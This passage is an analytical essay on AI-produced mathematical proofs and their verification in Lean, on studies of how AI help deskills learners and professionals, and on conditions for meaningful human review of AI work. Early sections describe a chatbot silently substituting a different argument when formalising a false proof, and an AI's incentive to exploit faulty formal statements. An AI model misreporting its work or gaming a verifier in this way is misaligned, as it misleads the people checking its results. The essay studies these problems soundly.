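theorem fermat_was_wrong : ∃ a b c : ℕ, a^3 + b^3 = c^3 :=
  ⟨0, 1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

The first line contains the claim that there are natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* such that *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³. The second line gives the values 0, 1 and 1. Lean accepts the proof because its natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Every step is valid, but the result has no bearing on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive numbers. Adding the conditions that *a* and *b* are greater than 0 produces the intended statement, and no proof of it exists.

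This slip is easy to spot in a single line, but a similar one is much harder to find when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions. Epoch AI, an organisation that tests AI systems, recently compiled 68 open problems for AI systems to solve in Lean. It took 50 formal statements from an existing Google project and had an AI system write the other 18. These are fairly simple and have passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that they may still contain errors. An AI system that is rewarded for any proof Lean accepts also has a strong incentive to exploit a faulty statement.

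Lean doesn't check whether a human-readable proof matches its Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave a chatbot a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a false proof. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it equals −1, while the original equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only the false proof, and was told that Lean had verified it, would think it was sound.

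This happens because an AI system translating an argument into Lean revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards the system for keeping to the original argument. If the original is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that such a breakdown can happen, and published a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. According to NPR's *AI solved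 one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours.

Mathematicians quickly came to believe the result because the Lean code passed, but they found the manuscript close to unreadable. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown complained that the manuscript doesn't distinguish important steps from routine ones or explain how its ideas connect. This matters because mathematicians had hoped that a solution would bring new tools for studying complicated flows, and perhaps better models of turbulence. Gómez-Serrano thinks the proof could still advance the field after serious rewriting.

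A month later, Bastounis and his colleagues, including Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared parts of the manuscript and the code and found that they contain different arguments. In one lemma, the manuscript bounds the solution of an equation in terms of a given function *F*. The lemma requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* to control the solution's first *m* derivatives. The closest theorem in the Lean code requires *m* + 5, so it proves less. The numbers differ because the two arguments use different infinite series. Elsewhere, the manuscript and the code use different methods to bound the same pressure term by different quantities.

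Neither discrepancy threatens the main result. The whole Lean proof passes, so its weaker estimate must have been enough. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong, and Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI has replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the discrepancies matter to anyone who wants to use the manuscript. Lean has not verified its four-derivative estimate, so a mathematician who uses that estimate for another problem has to check it by hand.

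Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no computer can do. The argument applies to a translator that must handle every possible text, so people can still compare one manuscript with its code. The three of them did this, and they describe the work as delicate and very slow.

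In early October, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The institute's rules require a deliberately long review before it awards a prize.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's next Millennium Prize claim raised the other difficulty, whether the formal statement is the intended one. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces with extreme accuracy, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically sound in four dimensions. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists in this sense and that it has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of existence but nothing new about the mass gap.

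The text of the proof ran to 1,147 pages and was not public at first. OpenAI gave it to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before they released it. AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians that advises AI companies on such releases, called for immediate publication. On 10 November, the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Its members had checked that the formal statement corresponded to the problem, but they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the text, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. After further criticism, the committee also released the text, by 26 November.

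The committee could reasonably vouch for a proof that its members did not fully understand, because with Lean they had to understand only the statement. But critics dispute the statement. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI has proved a weak kind of existence that the official problem description expressly excludes. Such a proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties physicists need. The description accepts it only with further results, such as the mass gap.

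Woit is hostile to the manuscript, which he calls "slop", but his point about the official description doesn't depend on that opinion. Edward Witten, who helped write the description, called the proof a "very important milestone", but he said this before the manuscript was public, and a proof can be a milestone without meeting the terms of the prize. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what a solution to the prize problem must prove.

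Woit also reports that other groups used AI agents to write their own readable accounts of the proof within hours of the code's release. These accounts may be useful, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that when Lean is translated back into English, somebody again has to confirm that the English matches the code.

### 722 manuscripts at once

Between these two announcements, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave a model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

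The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more to repair proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. OpenAI attributed the discovery to its own audit, although some press accounts credit outside experts.

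By late November, Lean proofs existed for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The other results lack even the assurance that a Lean proof gives the Navier–Stokes result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn. The true error rate is higher, but nobody can say by how much, since few people have read many of the manuscripts.

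The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that some of the texts were AI garbage that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier releases had. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in an essay republished by ACS (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

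If an expert needed 40 hours to read one manuscript properly, reading all 722 would take 28,880 hours, or about 16 working years of 1,800 hours each. A hundred experts could finish in a little over seven weeks, but only if the right specialists were free and willing.

Mathematicians might also decide not to read everything. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If the same share of the whole collection deserved a full reading, the total reading time would fall to less than four working years. But one mathematician's taste in one field is a weak basis for this estimate, and someone would still have to sort the manuscripts. The list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages, and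 Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called it overwhelming.

### How mathematicians have responded

More than 150 mathematicians had already raised concerns on 2 June, when they signed the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. Sixteen researchers had drafted it over eight months, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the declaration warns that AI systems produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs, and that reviewers will struggle to maintain their standards. The Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg added that errors would spread as people built new results on faulty ones. The sign error of 7 October was a small example, since it invalidated two manuscripts besides the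 one that contained it.

AGMAI formed in September. OpenAI had approached some of the future members about an advisory board, and they decided to set up an independent group instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Witten. They take no payment, and Hairer (2026) stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that no AI company takes part in their discussions.

The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. The resulting recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), start from the traditional norm that the authors of a paper understand its argument and take responsibility for it. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-assisted result, that person should publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. For papers "not yet understood by anybody", AGMAI asks the laboratory to do more:

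- rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a proper introduction and citations;
- formalise it as far as possible, and say clearly what remains unformalised;
- publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many comparable problems the model failed to solve;
- help pay for the work of understanding the result, without directing that work.

The last of these is the most unusual because it treats an unexplained proof as unfinished work and assigns part of the cost of finishing it to whoever released it. AGMAI calls on laboratories to publish significant results as soon as possible, even if nobody understands them yet. Delay would keep the people most able to understand a proof from starting on it, as happened with the Yang–Mills manuscript.

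OpenAI consulted the group before it released the 722 manuscripts and followed some of its advice. It reported how many problems it had tried and promised to fund workshops and conferences. OpenAI did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland also wants to see the problems that the model failed to solve, which would show what kinds of mathematics it is still bad at. The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

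Others object more to the profession's habits than to the manuscripts. Academic mathematics has mainly rewarded people for being the first to prove something, which makes little sense if a machine can produce the first proof in an afternoon. In late October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss what should replace this reward system. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities give credit for turning a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics, and count such work in hiring and promotion. It also says that authors remain responsible for their claims even if a computer has checked them.

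There is a good case for using results that nobody yet understands, because people can use a theorem to decide where to look and where not to. In October, for example, OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. If the disproof holds up, computer scientists have a reason to search for faster algorithms they had assumed did not exist, even before they can follow the argument. Michael Douglas of Harvard, who also served on the Yang–Mills committee, said the release of the 722 manuscripts had begun a new era for mathematics.

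Buzzard also points out that mathematicians already live with partial understanding. Some papers have 20 authors who each understand only one part, and he considers this normal. When such a paper turns out to have a problem, though, somebody can explain the part that failed, whereas a machine-written manuscript may have no part that anyone can explain. Mathematicians could still divide up a machine's proof in the same way and learn it piece by piece.

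### A delay or a lasting condition?

The latest of these reports came less than three months after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and referees can take years to review a long technical paper written by humans. It would be surprising if mathematicians already understood the new proofs, so their present confusion is weak evidence that they never will.

The complaints about the Navier–Stokes manuscript suggest that experts will eventually understand it. Its readers say that it is badly written and fails to mark what is important, which a good expositor can correct, but they don't say that its ideas are beyond them. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten Balabans would probably have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the main obstacle was the amount of work, and specialists who know Balaban's methods should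 be able to learn the proof.

The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging example. Fifty years after the first proof, every known proof still depends on a computer to check a long list of cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy well but have no short explanation of why all the cases work out, and there may not be one. A proof can remain half-understood indefinitely without doing much harm, as long as people trust the checker.

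The lack of understanding would prove to be only a delay if mathematicians began to lecture on the Navier–Stokes proof and answer questions about it without an AI system's help, or if someone published a much shorter version or used its central idea on a different equation. It would appear to be lasting if a strong group with time and money worked on the proof for several years and could still only confirm its steps one by one, without being able to say which idea makes the proof succeed or what would happen if one assumption changed. Being able to answer such questions is close to Naur's test of whether a programmer has the theory of a program.

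Mathematicians could also collectively fall behind even if people can understand every single proof. If laboratories released 722 manuscripts every month, and each took 40 hours to read, keeping up would take about 193 experts who did nothing but read. The profession could spare that many people, but few would volunteer while universities reward them for other work. At ten times the rate, it would need over 1,900 experts, and the backlog would probably grow faster than anyone could clear it. Mathematicians would then have to choose a small share of the results to understand and rely on Lean for the rest, or on trust if there was no formal proof.

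## How people lose skills, or never gain them, when machines do the work

The mathematicians who struggle with machine-written proofs learned their subject by writing proofs themselves. Students who let an AI system do that work may finish their training unable to judge any proof. People could lose oversight of machine outputs this way even if the outputs never became harder to follow.

### Three ways to end up without a skill

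Deskilling is the decline of a person's skill because a machine now does the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the skill at all. Mis-skilling happens when a person learns from the machine and picks up its errors. An engineer who wrote billing code for ten years and then left it to an AI system for five may be deskilled. A colleague who joined after the AI system arrived may never have acquired the skill. If the system wrongly rounds the tax on each line of an invoice instead of on the total, and she comes to believe this is correct, she is mis-skilled.

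Deskilling happens mainly through disuse. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues reviewed experiments on this in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998) and found that performance falls further the longer people go without practice, and that mental tasks suffer more than physical ones. But people can also perform worse without having forgotten anything. A doctor who expects software to point out every suspicious spot may look less carefully on a day when it is off, even though she could still find the spots if she tried. This lapse can appear within weeks, and it may end once she is used to working without the software again.

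Never-skilling happens when people skip the effort that learning takes. A learner normally attempts a problem, gets it wrong, finds out why and tries again. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down during practice but help them remember later. When an AI system supplies the answer, the learner avoids the difficulty but also misses much of the learning.

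Mis-skilling comes from copying a source that seems competent. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had volunteers classify simulated tissue samples with help from an AI system that always made the same kind of mistake. When the help stopped, they kept making that mistake. Most other experiments on skill use AI help that is nearly always right, so they cannot detect mis-skilling.

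### What a good test needs

Suppose the billing company wants to know whether an AI assistant has made its engineers worse at finding bugs. It has to test them without the assistant, or it will measure the engineers and the assistant together. It also needs a comparison group of engineers who haven't been using the assistant, ideally assigned at random, because engineers who like using AI may differ from those who avoid it.

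The company should then wait before testing, because someone who has just lost a helpful tool may be annoyed or out of rhythm, and this could pass by the next morning. Finally, both groups need similar bugs and deadlines, because engineers who face harder bugs in less time will find fewer of them, whatever has happened to their skills.

### Experienced professionals

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some growths there, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals judge doctors partly by their detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late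 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not on others. In the three months before it was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This study tested doctors without the tool and measured something that matters to patients. But it compared two periods, not two groups of doctors, and the periods differed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, 74% more than in the first. The doctors may not have been busier overall, since screening had stopped, but they were probably seeing a different mix of patients. Budzyń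 and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. However, the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Deskilling may not explain the whole fall. Even when the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. In 20 earlier randomised trials, such software had raised detection by about 8 points on average, so it should have more than made up for the lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without the software. Another possible explanation is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed about the same per colonoscopy.

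*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. A Norwegian trial has since tested for deskilling and found no evidence of it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

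| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse once the software was removed than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using the software by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If both results are right, the Polish doctors may have become temporarily less attentive without losing any skill.

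The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out deskilling, though. Its statistical margin for the experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The inexperienced group also had about 17 months more practice by then, so one might have expected them to improve anyway.

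The evidence from accountants covers a longer period but is weaker. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied a group who had used automated (non-AI) software for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. Ten years without practice could plausibly cause this, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much they would have forgotten without the software.

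### Learners

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to AI help. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write complete, correct code for both tasks.

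Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because writing questions to it took some people over 30% of their time.

The programmers who worked without AI made more errors specific to Trio, The Decoder notes. Shen and Tamkin attribute those programmers' higher quiz scores to resolving the errors on their own. This fits the idea that people learn from difficulty. Both groups took the quiz right after the tasks, so the study can't show how long the gap in scores lasts.

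Bastani and colleagues found a similar harm among nearly 1,000 high-school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025). As Tsipursky (2026) recounts in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, some students practised mathematics with a chatbot that would give them answers, some with an AI tutor that steered them towards working the problem out, and some with no AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor than with no AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, a harm that a school could not have seen from the practice scores alone. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

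In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), Barcaui randomly assigned undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test about six weeks later. Those who had used ChatGPT remembered less.

AI help can also affect how hard people try, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a chatbot that had been given the answers, so they could get a solution just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

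| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone but only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot, since a weak student could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test taken before the practice. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

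A quarter of an hour is too short for people to forget how to subtract fractions, so these results do not show deskilling in the sense of lost knowledge. The participants with the chatbot had missed some practice and may have cared less. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine answer in seconds, working alone feels slow and tiring by comparison. The participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist. It is unclear whether they would have given up as easily at work, or the next day.

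In a smaller experiment, the effect depended on the measure. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles about putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, one group had no help, while two others could give up points to learn the position of one object. This took a small number of points in one group and slightly more in the other. In the final phase, without help, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had needed fewer points for help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had no help. The groups' overall improvement differed in the expected direction, but the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical standard.

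Outside the laboratory, the evidence on learners is at most suggestive. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most of the junior developers thought that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading documentation and experimenting. One expected never to become as good as people who grew up without it. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) describes a review of 58 studies of AI agents in programming education, about two-thirds of which reported superficial learning from over-reliance. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise in a style that resembles AI-assisted work, but it does not show that AI caused the change.

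### The essay-writing study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study in this field and one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues split 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays over three sessions with a chatbot, a search engine or no tool. Sensors on the scalp recorded their brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG). Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and changed conditions, so that those who had used the chatbot wrote without a tool. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that the chatbot users had the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. They concluded that people who use chatbots for a long time may accumulate "cognitive debt".

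In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. Some of the study's comparisons rest on two to four essays per group. They also object that the analysis counted connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, which does not measure how active either group's brains were. Even if connections were weak, the cause could be lower motivation or a change of strategy rather than a declining ability to think.

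The finding about quotation is easier to interpret, but failing to remember sentences that a chatbot wrote for her doesn't necessarily mean that a person has become worse at writing. Stanković and colleagues add that people who used the search engine quoted as well as those with no tool, although the idea of cognitive debt predicts that they would fall between that group and the chatbot users. The fourth session tested people without their tool after several months, but it had few participants, and they wrote on topics they had already seen. The study gives some reason to think that people engage less with text they did not write, but little reason to believe that chatbots damage the brain or cause a lasting decline in thinking.

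### People who kept or gained skill

Professional Go players made better decisions after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a superhuman program to evaluate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice.

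Tournament rules forbid players to consult programs during a game, so these moves show what people can do alone. Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals who avoided the programs, so the rise could have another cause. That cause would have had to appear at the same moment, after decades with little change. Some players have surely memorised opening moves that the programs favour, but memorising cannot explain the new moves that players invented themselves.

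Workers can also learn skills from an AI system and keep them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live conversations. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents improved most. Tsipursky reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of the gain when it broke down. The newer agents had apparently picked up habits of the better ones. The breakdowns were a natural test of how agents performed without the tool, but they were brief and occurred at a single company.

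An AI tutor can also teach better than a good class. Kestin, Miller and colleagues compared the two among 194 physics students at Harvard in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025). Their tutor led students through a problem one step at a time and was instructed not to give the full solution. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor as in class, and in less time. But the test came immediately afterwards and covered two topics, and Harvard students may need less encouragement than most to think for themselves.

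The best-known studies on both sides all observed people without the tool, but they vary in how well they meet the other requirements.

| Study | Comparison group | Delay before the test | Similar cases and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | None, only an earlier period | None, with AI still in use on other days | Doubtful |
| Pedersen and colleagues | None, only an earlier phase | Tested over the months after removal | Partly, by adjustment |
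| Shen and Tamkin | Random | None | Yes |
| Bastani and colleagues | Random | Short | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Random | None | Yes |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Agents without the assistant | None | Roughly |
| Shin and colleagues | None, only earlier decades | Varies | Yes, the same game |

Most of the experiments with good comparison groups tested people right after the task, and most of the studies of real careers lacked such groups. It is therefore well established that AI help can reduce what people learn in a single session, but much less certain that experienced professionals lose skills they already have.

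### What separates the good cases from the bad

The most obvious difference is whether the person still does the thinking. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Shen and Tamkin found six ways people used the assistant, with average quiz scores ranging from 24% to 86%. Those who asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions did well. Wu and colleagues found that improvement depended more on how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help than on how often they asked.

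These comparisons are less convincing than they look, because people chose how to use the AI. In the fractions experiment, participants who had the chatbot but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, while those who never had it solved 77%. Both groups had worked almost entirely alone, so the chatbot can hardly explain the gap. Those who ignored it were probably already more able or more determined, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints. The trial by Bastani and colleagues is better evidence, because students were randomly assigned to the chatbot or the tutor. In that trial, withholding answers prevented the harm but did not raise exam scores above those of students without AI.

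The support agents learned even though the assistant wrote replies for them, so ready-made answers do not always prevent learning. Tsipursky suggests that the agents benefited from revising the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted. The replies may also have helped because a good reply to one angry customer can work with the next, whereas copying the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 does not help someone solve another fraction problem.

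Motivation probably matters as well. Go professionals earn their living in games where they can't use a program, so they study its moves to learn what they can use themselves. An employee who will always have an AI assistant has no such incentive, and her employer may prefer that she spend the time finishing more work.

### Worse without the tool, or worse at judging it?

All these studies tested people without the tool, but a person who oversees an AI system usually has it running in front of her. Losing the skill to do a task alone would make her a worse judge of the system's work only if judging requires that skill.

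Someone who has forgotten how to do long division can still check a calculator's answer. If it gives 7,536 ÷ 48 = 157, she can multiply 157 by 48 to get 7,536, or notice that 7,500 ÷ 50 is 150, which is close. If she types an extra zero and gets 1,570, the same estimate exposes the mistake. But she needs a sense of how large the answer should be and has to know that the problem calls for division. If she has lost these too, she cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

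In colonoscopy, at the other extreme, a doctor can find out that the software has missed a growth only by seeing it herself, which takes the same skill she uses when she works alone. If the Polish doctors lost some of that skill, they also became worse at catching the software's misses. If they only paid less attention when the software was off, it is harder to say how well they would check it when it was on. Even a skilled person may stop checking a machine that is usually right, but that is a lapse of vigilance rather than a loss of skill.

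Shen and Tamkin's programming quiz tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise an AI system. It left out writing code, partly because people can easily fix syntax errors with an AI query or a web search. Learners who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on debugging, which directly supports the inference that relying on AI can leave people less able to supervise it. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants also found fewer planted errors in programs they had produced with a chatbot than in ones they had written by hand. Both experiments lasted only a single session, however.

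Other results have little to do with how well people judge work. A person who cannot quote her essay may still know whether its argument is sound, and a slower puzzle-solver may be just as good at spotting a wrong solution. Using a tool can even make someone a better judge of it. An accountant who has used a program for ten years may know that it mishandles leap years, which a colleague who works by hand would have no reason to know.

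Researchers could test the inference directly by randomly assigning trainees to learn a job with or without AI. Several months later, they would give both groups the same AI system, plant errors in its work and count how many each group catches. None of the studies above did this. Such an experiment would also show which skills people can safely give up.

### Plato, calculators and earlier alarms

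The worry is much older than computers. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in about 370 BC, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the art of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, because they will rely on written marks instead of exercising their memories. They will read a great deal without proper teaching, and will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions and only repeats the same thing.

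Thamus was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite a long poem. Most would still consider writing worth the loss, because libraries hold far more than anyone could memorise. People often mention this story to suggest that fears about AI will one day look as quaint as his. The comparison shows that a skill can decline without disaster, as long as something else does what the skill was for. It doesn't show that this will always happen, because people who cite only writing are choosing a technology that turned out well.

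An AI system may also leave its user less to do than a book or a calculator does. A reader has to follow a book's argument and decide whether to believe it, and a calculator's user has to decide what to calculate. An AI system can take over these steps. Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American that generative AI is the first technology to automate thinking and interpretation, which people had long considered uniquely human. Thamus's complaint about seeming wise may also suit AI better than it suited writing, because a chatbot, unlike a book, answers questions. Someone who has one at hand can seem wise even when questioned.

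Calculators are a more useful comparison because researchers have tested their effects. Hembree and Dessart reviewed 79 studies in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). Students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and average students often improved. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when heavy use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills. Schools kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived, so these results may not apply where a tool replaces practice altogether.

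### The missing years

No study has yet followed AI users and similar non-users for many years. Liu and colleagues' experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour, Kosmyna and colleagues' sessions were spread over four months, and the Norwegian doctors' three phases took one to two years on average. Rinta-Kahila's accountants had used their software for over a decade, but he studied them only after they had lost it. Short-term effects might accumulate over a career, or they might fade as people learn to use AI more sensibly.

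AI researchers have shown little interest in deskilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found none on the subject. A keyword search can miss papers, and much of this work appears in medical and education journals. Long studies are also becoming harder to run, because they would need a comparison group willing to go without AI for years, and the few people who volunteered would probably not resemble everyone else.

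## Why a human reviewer can stop being a real check

A reviewer who has kept all her skills can still fail to stop a machine's mistakes. The billing company might ask its best engineer to approve each change its AI system writes, but arrange her work so that she has little chance of catching a bad one.

### What a reviewer needs

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in and a way to change the result. She also has to understand the evidence and, as Sterz and colleagues stress, want to prevent harm. An organisation can neglect any of these conditions and still name a person as responsible.

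An engineer who sees only an AI system's summary of its change lacks the facts, because the summary may leave out a test that failed. It also matters whether she sees the machine's view before forming her own. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees a computer's estimate that a defendant is likely to reoffend then tends to notice whatever in the case fits that estimate. Even with all the facts, an engineer may not understand the change, because it is too complex or because she never learned to read such code.

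Lack of time can make the other conditions irrelevant. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in an active conflict approved an AI targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. They mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic and did not examine why the system had classified someone as a target.

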